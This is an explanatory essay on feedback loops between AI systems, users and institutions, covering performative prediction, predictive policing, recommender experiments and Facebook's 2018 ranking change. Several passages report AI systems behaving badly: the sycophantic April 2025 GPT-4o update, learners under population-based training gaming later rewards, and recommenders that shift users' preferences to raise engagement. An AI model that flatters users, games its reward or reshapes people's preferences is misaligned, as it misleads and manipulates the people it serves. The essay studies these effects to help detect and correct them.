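# Feedback loops between AI systems, people and institutions, and the slow harm they can cause

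## What is a feedback loop between AI, people and institutions?

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the conditions that later shape that system or its replacement. For example, when a heater warms a room, the warmer air makes the thermostat switch the heater off. AI systems and the people who use them also form feedback loops. AI systems write text, answer questions, and choose which posts, products and routes people see. People act on some of this output, and engineers then build the next version partly from records of what people wrote, did and liked. An error in one version can therefore affect people's behaviour and, through it, the next version, where the error may be larger, smaller or gone.

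Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, propose a field of study around this exchange. They define coevolution as a process "in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other". (Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use the word more literally, for natural selection among AI systems that depend on human support.) Pedreschi and his co-authors grant that people and technology have always shaped each other, and that librarians and television advertisements steered choices long before software did. They think the degree of influence has changed. Recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, now run on every kind of online platform. They tailor suggestions to the individual and record both the suggestion and the choice, and their operators can retrain them quickly with little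 human oversight.

Their account centres on platforms and users. Institutions are also part of the loop, because a company, a school or a government adapts to AI too, and its rules then bind people who may never have used the system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes this wider loop, in which users keep adjusting to AI while user feedback, organisational practice, regulation and retraining keep changing the AI.

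### One turn of the loop

A full turn has four steps.

1. An AI system produces something or puts things in order: an answer, an article, a ranked list of posts or routes.
2. People who see the output change what they do.
3. Institutions respond to the changed behaviour with new rules, habits or purchases.
4. The changed behaviour and the new rules reach the next system as data, ratings or requirements.

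Navigation apps are an everyday example. In 2017, as Pedreschi and colleagues recount, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps directed drivers off congested highways and onto the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. So many drivers followed the advice that residents could not get out of their driveways. Pedreschi and colleagues don't report any response by the town, but if its council closed the streets to through traffic at rush hour, the app makers would have to add the closure to their maps. The apps also base new routes on recent travel times, which depend partly on how drivers responded to earlier advice.

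Many loops skip the third step. A video site can use clicks to make new recommendations without any institution reacting. When institutions do react, the effects reach further, including to people like those stuck in their driveways, who may not have been using an app.

### How AI systems take in human behaviour

A chatbot's underlying model usually does not change during a conversation. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) distinguish three processes that people often confuse: adapting within the current conversation, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model's parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned).

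The parameters get most of their content from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, including text, pictures and audio, over weeks or months. Much of this material comes from across the internet, so it includes text written by AI systems and text written by people under the influence of earlier ones. Repeated training on model-written text can reduce models' quality and variety, a problem known as model collapse. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, worry about an earlier step, the influence of AI on people themselves. A developer can filter out machine-written pages or use an archive from before chatbots, but neither measure makes new human writing independent of AI if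 the people writing it have already picked up their phrasing or opinions from a model.

After pretraining, a model goes through preference training, which adjusts it towards answers that people prefer or that a model of people's ratings scores highly. The model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail one such update, made in April 2025 to the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before launch, it also tested the candidate model on a small group of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

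Conversations with AI systems can become training material. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Some keep the chats indefinitely, and four appear to train on children's chats. The researchers relied on the policies, which often leave out essential information, and did not observe any training. Stanford University (2025) reported that some of the companies let consumers opt out and others do not, and that Anthropic had just made training on chats the default for its Claude chatbot.

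Recommender systems rely on clicks, follows and dwell time, which is how long someone lingers on an item. These signals are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A user can click only on what the system shows, so a log of clicks partly reflects the system's own earlier selections. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) adds search queries and online discussions to the list of material that flows back into training.

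A feedback loop can also run through an assistant's memory. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as a way of carrying a person's preferences, projects and constraints into later conversations. The model's parameters do not have to change for memory to alter the assistant's next answer to that person, so a loop can run between the two of them without affecting anyone else.

### Positive feedback, negative feedback and closed loops

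In positive feedback, a change leads to more change in the same direction, while in negative feedback, the response to a change limits or reverses it. The terms don't indicate whether the effect is good or bad.

A simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, described by Pedreschi and colleagues, shows positive feedback. Each day the software sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Officers find crimes where they patrol, so those districts report more crime, and the software uses these reports in its next predictions and sends officers back. Over many rounds the simulated map of crime drifts away from the historical record, although nobody in the simulation has started committing more or less crime. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives a similar example from housing, where algorithms' price predictions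 can influence real prices, which then feed the next predictions. This is called performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it.

Feedback from traffic can also reverse an app's recommendation. If an app recommends an "eco-friendly" route to too many drivers, the route becomes congested and is no longer eco-friendly. An app that measures the slowdown may then send drivers elsewhere.

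The GPT-4o episode contains both kinds of feedback. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward probably amplified a shift towards sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Early testers seemed to like the result, which helped it reach launch. The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals had led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. This correction was negative feedback working through an institution. It took only days, but the shift was easy to see, since OpenAI itself described the model as noticeably more sycophantic. The same shift spread over two years of updates might have gone unnoticed.

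A disturbance grows if the loop's gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The gain is the size of a change after one full turn of the loop, divided by its size before. If an error affects 8 answers in 100, a gain of 0.5 reduces that to 4 after one turn and 2 after the next, while a gain of 1.5 raises it to 12 and then 18. Knowing that a loop exists is therefore not enough to predict whether an error will grow.

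Evidence for one link also does not show that a loop exists. A closed loop is one in which researchers have shown every link, including the one back to the AI system. Most studies cover a single link. For instance, Huszár and colleagues compared Twitter users who saw a personalised timeline with users who saw posts in reverse chronological order. Personalisation substantially amplified political messages, and it amplified mainstream right-wing parties more than left-wing ones. This is good evidence of how ranking affects what users see, but it does not show whether users changed their behaviour or whether any such change later altered the ranking.

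Pedreschi and colleagues argue that to study the whole loop, researchers need records that follow the same system through successive rounds and show what it recommended, how users reacted, and how the operator retrained it on those reactions. Existing data typically contain only the users' choices, without the recommendations that preceded them, and outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain. The gap is partly due to limited access, since the platforms own most of the data. Research on chatbots had a similar gap in mid-2026. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which people who used the same model produced more similar work, and they note that nobody had yet studied what happens when such work trains the next model.

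Separate findings about individual links may not show a complete loop when combined. A link that holds for Twitter users may not hold for office workers asking a chatbot for advice, and if any one link is weak, the loop's effect will fade.

### Harm without a decisive event

Much of the concern about these loops is about slow damage, and some of the vocabulary for it comes from the debate over existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to such an outcome. The decisive hypothesis, Kasirzadeh's name for the conventional picture, involves an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system that humans cannot control. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering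 event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate. Feedback loops matter to her account because they can carry an initial disturbance around the network repeatedly, magnifying it each time. She allows for partial recoveries along the way.

Kasirzadeh makes the case with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and economic upheaval make one another worse. A scenario like this can show that such a sequence of events is coherent, but not how likely it is.

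Accumulative harm, in the broad sense, is harm that builds up over many individually acceptable uses or decisions, without one decisive event. This slow harm can affect a single user, a profession or a civilisation, and it counts even if it does not end in collapse. It overlaps with what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risks, which follow from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI" throughout the economy and society. They count effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks, and treat malicious use and malfunctions separately. Systemic harm comes from wide use of the technology but need not build up gradually, so mass layoffs in a single month could be systemic without being accumulative. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models.

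Safety testing may miss harm that arises this way. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for people's tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, which they attribute to safety work's focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checks the replies one at a time would pass them all. But over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same interpretation, and the user finds it harder to consider alternatives.

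Li and his co-authors give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. The first is salience. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such clear record. The second, attribution, is harder still. If a user grows more isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may be driving the use, or both. They cite a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues that had this problem. The interaction modes and conversation types that the researchers assigned had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so the trial could not show that the extra use was the cause. The third reason is measurement. A test of outputs has a target and a scoring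 rule, whereas a study of changes in people needs a baseline, a duration and a defensible idea of what counts as worse, and its average may conceal a subgroup that came to harm.

These reasons explain how a real harm could escape notice, but they are not evidence that one has occurred, because we would also see no harm if there were none. Li and colleagues warn against treating repeated use as harmful in itself. Repetition is how people learn, advice is supposed to change what people think, and one study they cite found that AI companions reduced loneliness, at least momentarily. Anyone who alleges harm has to name the adverse outcome and trace its connection to AI use. Li and colleagues' firmest claim is only that finding no problems in a sample of outputs does not establish that a system is safe for sustained use.

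Researchers who study these loops often discuss three possible harms. Human oversight may weaken as the people who supervise AI systems come to check them less. Beliefs may lock in, so that one view dominates and becomes very hard to change even when evidence goes against it. Influence may become concentrated among fewer people, or people in general may lose it step by step as AI replaces their participation in the economy, culture and the state, a hypothesis known as gradual disempowerment.

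## When does a loop amplify an error?

An error that enters a loop only once will fade if the gain is below 1, but many errors have a lasting cause. A scoring system that slightly favours flattery pushes the model towards it in every round of training, and each push adds to what remains of the earlier ones.

If the push is s and the gain is g, the total shift is s after the first turn, s + gs after the second, and s + gs + g²s after the third. If g is between 0 and 1, the total approaches s/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, it grows without limit. The shift could be in a bias, people's trust in a system, or the share of decisions that follow its advice.

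| Gain | Shift after 3 turns | After 10 turns | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75s | 2.0s | 2s |
| 0.9 | 2.7s | 6.5s | 10s |
| 1 | 3s | 10s | no limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3s | 15.9s | no limit |

It is hard to tell from the first few turns whether a loop will level off. After three turns, the loop with a gain of 0.9 looks much like the one with a gain of 1.1, but only the first will do so. Small mistakes in estimating the gain matter most when it is close to 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the final shift from 2s to about 2.2s, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the shift from 10s to 20s.

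With negative feedback, the gain g is below zero. At a gain of −0.5, the effect swings back and forth and settles at two thirds of the original push. If g is below −1, each response is stronger than the change that caused it, so the swings keep growing.

In a simple chain, the gain of the whole loop is the product of the gains of its links. This matters when retraining amplifies bias, which Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023) compare to compound interest in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*. In one of their examples, a sentencing system treats a group too harshly. Longer prison terms make it harder for members of that group to return to ordinary life, so more of them reoffend, and the new offences enter the data for the next system. They expect the amplification rate in their toy model to be above 1 because researchers have found models whose decisions are more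 biased than their training data.

That finding covers only the link from data to decisions. If a model exaggerates a bias by 20% but only half of the bias in its decisions reaches the next training set, the gain is 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6. The bias would still grow larger than the original, but it would eventually level off.

### Performative prediction

A bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a general theory of predictions that affect the outcomes they predict.

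Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model in use, and write it as D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters. D(θ) describes the applicants and repayments that the bank will see if it uses that model to make decisions. When the bank retrains, it collects data from D(θ), finds the parameters that minimize average error on those data, and starts using the new model. The new model produces a new distribution, and the cycle repeats.

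Whether the cycle settles depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by "earth mover's distance", the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into another, as if both were piles of soil.
- The smoothness, β, limits how sharply the slope of the error function can change when the data or the parameters change.
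- The curvature, γ, is a minimum for how steeply the error rises away from the best parameters. High curvature means that the data pin the parameters down firmly.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two models differ by some amount, their retrained successors differ by at most εβ/γ times that amount, so εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop's gain. If it is below 1, retraining always converges on a single stable point, a model that retraining would leave unchanged. If it is 1 or more, convergence is not guaranteed. The paper gives examples in which retraining then never settles, but other loops may still settle because their actual gain can be lower than εβ/γ.

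In a numerical version of their coin-flip example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A model trained on the first flips forecasts 70%, which raises the chance to 74%. The next model forecasts 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and over further rounds the forecast and the chance both approach 75%. The formula s/(1 − g) gives the same result, since a push (s) of 20 points away from even odds and a gain (g) of 0.2 produce a total shift of 25 points.

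Another of their examples has no stable point. The outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so successive models forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Drivers would produce the same pattern if they all avoided whichever road the app had just labelled busy.

Retraining can settle even when feedback is strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes with two parts, one that the model cannot influence and one that follows its last prediction. For a video site, the first part might be a video's quality and the second the extra viewing it gets because the site expected it to do well and promoted it. Each retrained prediction is then a fixed amount set by quality, plus β times the previous prediction. (Here β is the feedback strength, not the smoothness above.) The prediction settles if β is between −1 and 1.

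When feedback is stronger, Hardt adds regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. A penalty of size δ divides the gain by 1 + δ. If β is 1.5, the predictions grow for ever without a penalty, but a penalty of 1 cuts the gain to 0.75, and the predictions settle at values proportional to quality.

### Why a stable point may not be a good one

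A stable model fits the data it helped create. The bank in the first example could end up accurately forecasting defaults that its own interest rates had caused, and an auditor who compared the forecasts with repayments would find nothing wrong. The coin is stable at 75%, five points further from even odds than it would be with a neutral forecast.

Minimising the error doesn't solve this either. For the coin, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though the real chance of heads would then be only about 77%. This overconfident forecast has the lowest error because it pushes the coin towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

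In a hypothetical admissions example from Microsoft Research, students in two groups decide whether to invest in their education based on their chance of admission. Qualified students in the first group score above 1200 on the SAT, a US admissions test, while qualified students in the second score above 1500. A university sets its threshold at 1400, which excludes some qualified students in the first group and makes investing less worthwhile for that group. The next year there are fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500, so the university raises the threshold to 1500, which reduces the incentive again. The underlying model gives a more general result that when no single rule is best for every group, all the stable outcomes can leave some group worse off. Subsidising education raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in the model. Separate admission rules for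 each group sometimes helped, but sometimes kept a group's qualification rate low when it had started low.

Hardt's result has a similar limit. The predictions keep the videos in order of quality if feedback is equally strong for all of them, but may not if it varies. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and a gain of 0.5, and another has a quality of 0.8 and a gain of 0.8. The prediction settles at 2 for the first and 4 for the second, so the worse video ends up with twice the predicted viewing time. The part of the outcome that the model cannot influence could also be an old prejudice rather than quality, and retraining would then preserve that prejudice.

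### Predictive policing in simulations

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Researchers have studied its feedback loops more closely than most others, mainly by simulating software that US police forces adopted in the 2010s and many have since abandoned.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance one starts with 11 recorded incidents and the other with 10. Each day the police patrol the district with more recorded incidents and find one more there. After 100 days the totals are 111 and 10. Every new record is accurate, but the totals are badly misleading because nobody looked in the second district.

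Much of the error's growth here comes from the rule for sending patrols, since a difference of one record decides where every patrol goes. If the patrol chose a district at random in proportion to the records, the first district would on average keep its initial 52% share. The error would persist but not grow on average, although chance could move the share up or down.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest US vendors, to police drug-crime data from Oakland, California, running it for each day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but some largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm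 would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

So far, a biased record produces biased predictions, but there is no loop. Lum and Isaac then added a loop by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and feeding the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The predicted crime rate in targeted areas moved further and further above the rate elsewhere. The direction of the result is informative, but its size depends on the 20%, which they did not measure. One objection is that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were also a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the description.

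*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why the loop between crime records and patrols can run away. It models the records as an urn of balls, with one colour for each district. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which district the officer visits, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When both districts have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols is random and depends on the starting records, so patrols don't reliably settle at an equal split. When an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols.

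This urn contains only discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Police also receive reported incidents, such as emergency calls, which can come from a district with no officers in it. Ensign and colleagues found that reports weaken the loop without removing it. When they paired the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, the top district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. With discovered incidents alone, it got 100%. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, their formula gives about 60%. But when they simulated the PredPol algorithm itself, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

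Their correction gives a find less weight the more likely officers were to patrol that district. If officers go to one district on 90% of days and another on 10%, they will find nine times as much crime in the first even if the true rates are equal. The software therefore discards 90% of finds from the first district and 10% from the second, which makes the expected counts equal. Survey statisticians use the same idea when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Reported incidents don't depend on patrols, so they don't need correcting. In the simulations, the corrected forecasts appeared to centre on the true crime rates.

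The correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol. In the example that ended with 111 and 10 records, the second district had none, and no weighting can recover crimes that nobody had a chance of finding. Ensign and colleagues also assumed that the crimes victims report and patrols find track true crime, and they warn that the correction may fail if this is wrong. It could be wrong if victims in some districts report a smaller share of crimes. In a simulation based on Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, districts with lower reporting rates got fewer predicted hotspots than their actual crime warranted.

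Police were also creating such loops before they had prediction software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing with traditional hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers to areas with high recorded crime. In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, both methods developed bias through feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, the opposite of Lum and Isaac's result. The direction of the error seems to depend on a city's records as well as the algorithm.

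### What happened in the field

The main field test of bias was a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Officers received a map of 20 small target areas each day, with random assignment deciding whether it came from the algorithm or a human analyst. Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

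This is evidence against the worry that the algorithm would immediately make arrests more skewed than analysts' maps did, but it is weak evidence about a slow loop. The trial compared individual days, and any drift in the crime records over the months could have affected both kinds of map. The analysts' choices may also have reflected decades of uneven policing, so the algorithm could be no worse than the analysts and still be biased. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft, where feedback should be weaker than for drug offences. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for systems built on arrests or personal information. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigated PredPol's predictions, noted that the company's founders had carried out this research.

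Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people instead of places, came closer to a closed loop. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, describe how patrols supplied new data on whom officers had met, and the software then gave priority to people with more police contact. An evaluation of the list's first version by the research organisation RAND, cited in a July 2026 review by the US think tank R Street Institute, found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to become shooting victims. The link from police contact back to the score was part of the list's design. The evaluation supports the link from listing to arrest, but only as a correlation, because people on the list may have been more likely to be arrested anyway.

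Chicago ended the list in 2019. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, the Californian city where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. R Street concludes that standalone products have largely receded, while prediction has moved into broader police software. SoundThinking, for example, took over the clients of PredPol's successor, Geolitica, and now sells prediction as part of a larger package.

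Police still use forecasting, however. UK forces are running pilots and applications that include predicting crime hotspots, according to SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI*. In the United States, *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that Border Patrol units analyse financial data and have local police pull over people they do not suspect of any particular crime. If such a stop counted towards later suspicion, police attention alone could raise a person's risk score, as it could in Chicago.

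### What the mathematics leaves out

The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that a model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. This assumption can fail when people notice the system and change their behavior. Matias and Wright recount that in 2012 Instagram restricted searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders, and the promoters adapted and became more popular. A forecast based on users' earlier behavior would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. People may also stop following a system that makes bad predictions, which lowers the gain. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys newer models that include this loss of trust and responses that develop over time. Retraining can still settle in these models, but only under further assumptions about how strongly people react.

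Criminals may also respond to patrols by staying away, which the two-district example leaves out. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4% when typical patrols followed the algorithm's map and 3.5% when they followed the analysts' map, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols prevent burglaries, victims report fewer of them, and the next forecast for that area goes down. This negative feedback counteracts the effect of patrols finding more crime, and either effect could be stronger.

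Delays in correcting an error matter because the loop keeps running while people work out what is wrong. If an error grows by 20% with each monthly retraining and an audit takes a year to lead to a correction, the error will be almost nine times its original size by then. A late correction can also overshoot because the people making it are responding to conditions that have already changed.

A city council can also end a loop with a ban, whatever the loop's gain, or alter it by changing how officers patrol. Such rule changes make the gain harder to measure. Hardt shows that, under constant conditions, one can estimate the gain from just two successive retrainings by comparing the size of the second change in the predictions with that of the first. If a police force rewrites its patrol policy between the two retrainings, a smaller second change could come from weak feedback or from the new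 policy, and the predictions alone aren't enough to tell which.

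## Do systems trained on human reactions change the people who react?

Suppose a video site retrains its recommender on clicks, and clicks rise by 10%. The new version may be better at finding videos that people already wanted, or it may have changed what people want, so that they now enjoy the videos the site has plenty of. The click count and the reward that shapes the next version would be the same either way.

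### Serving preferences or shifting them

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A recommender can cause one by changing its users' interests or by changing who its users are. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, and the remaining audience may be easier to predict. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm makes a driver brake and prevents the predicted crash.

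Engineers can try to prevent manipulation by training a system only on its immediate reward, so that it gains nothing from changing how users react later. Krueger and colleagues tested this safeguard with a simple repeated game. In each round, a learner could keep half a point or give it up to add a full point to the next round's reward. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should always keep the half point, and with ordinary training the learners almost always did.

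The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often gave up the half point, even though the reward for each round had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same procedure improved accuracy but also made users' interests drift further. The simulation assumed that seeing an article raises interest in its topic, so it shows what a training procedure can exploit but not how real readers respond.

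Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a product for weeks and keep the one people use most. A version can win such a test because of how it changed its users, even if its training rewarded only the next click.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to measure how recommender systems change users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, and calculate engagement by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a user who starts with a preference of 1 for news and 0 for gossip, a gossip item scores 0. If months of gossip reverse the user's preferences, the same item scores 1, and an ordinary engagement metric records an improvement.

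Their remedy is to also score the chosen items by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. If items score well only by the preferences the recommender induced, the system deserves a closer look. The table gives average total scores for 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
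|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained on long-term engagement did best on the usual metric, but the items it recommended were worthless by the standards users had started with. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced measured engagement by about 30%. This kind of penalty can also discourage good influence, such as helping someone discover jazz.

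Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulating users would be rewarded. The simulated users drift towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, and some preferences make users more predictable. The researchers noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this unwanted influence occurs in practice.

### Field experiments on feeds

Researchers can test for influence on real people by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing political party. A common measure is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party's supporters from 0 to 100.

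In the largest early tests, none of three changes to social media feeds had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. In separate experiments, they restored a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, and showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The chronological feed did reduce use of the platforms and substantially change the political content people saw.

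Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X (formerly Twitter) to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Unlike the Meta researchers, they could study the effect of switching the algorithm on, because 1,206 participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

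Among those 1,206 people, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching did not affect party identification or affective polarisation. Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off did not significantly affect any of the political attitudes measured.

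The difference may come from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and users who newly switched to it began following such accounts. Turning off the algorithm does not undo those follows. By the end, even these users' chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

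This evidence covers more of a loop than most studies do, from the feed to a user's behaviour and back to that user's feed. The evidence for the last step comes from a small group who let the researchers record their feeds, and nobody observed X retraining its algorithm on the new follows. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react to the algorithm differently from other users. Most Facebook users had seen algorithmic feeds for years before the 2020 experiments, so removing those feeds for three months may have come too late to show their effects. This explanation is plausible but untested.

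Another possibility is that a chronological feed is too blunt a change. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted posts that express partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign and reordered their feeds using a browser extension and a language model. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

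Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of the long-term change in US polarisation. The confidence intervals are wide, though, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it could not show whether the effects lasted.

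In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test, following 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives, including one that favoured posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion and another that added news from credible outlets. On average across the five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. An overall index of polarisation fell by a tiny 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

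If a feed and its user kept amplifying each other's effects, months of treatment might produce a larger change than a week. These two experiments show no sign of that, but they changed the feeds in different ways, and the longer one affected only desktop use. Stray and colleagues suspect that their participants had already settled into a new equilibrium.

It is also uncertain how strongly engagement rewards favour hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Their changes to the feed had no significant effect on time spent on X. In the longer experiment, the alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and Reddit by 12, but increased use of X by 19. By contrast, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies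 Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalisation and a reward for engagement together increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

Experiments on individual users can miss effects on the platform as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would make the debate on X less segregated, because users would spread their attention more evenly across the accounts they already follow. A survey of each user's attitudes would miss this effect, as well as changes in what people post, which affect both the treatment and control groups.

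### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

People who post on social media learn from the reactions they get. Li and colleagues cite research in which positive feedback on expressions of moral outrage made users more likely to express outrage later. Publishers and political parties can make the same adjustment deliberately, with staff who track engagement.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", with more posts from friends and family and more conversation. The Wall Street Journal described the results in September 2021, using leaked internal documents. In Facebook's scoring system, a like was worth one point and a substantial comment 30. Posts that started arguments could therefore score very highly.

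Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. The head of BuzzFeed, a news and entertainment site, complained to Facebook that the site's most divisive material was doing best.

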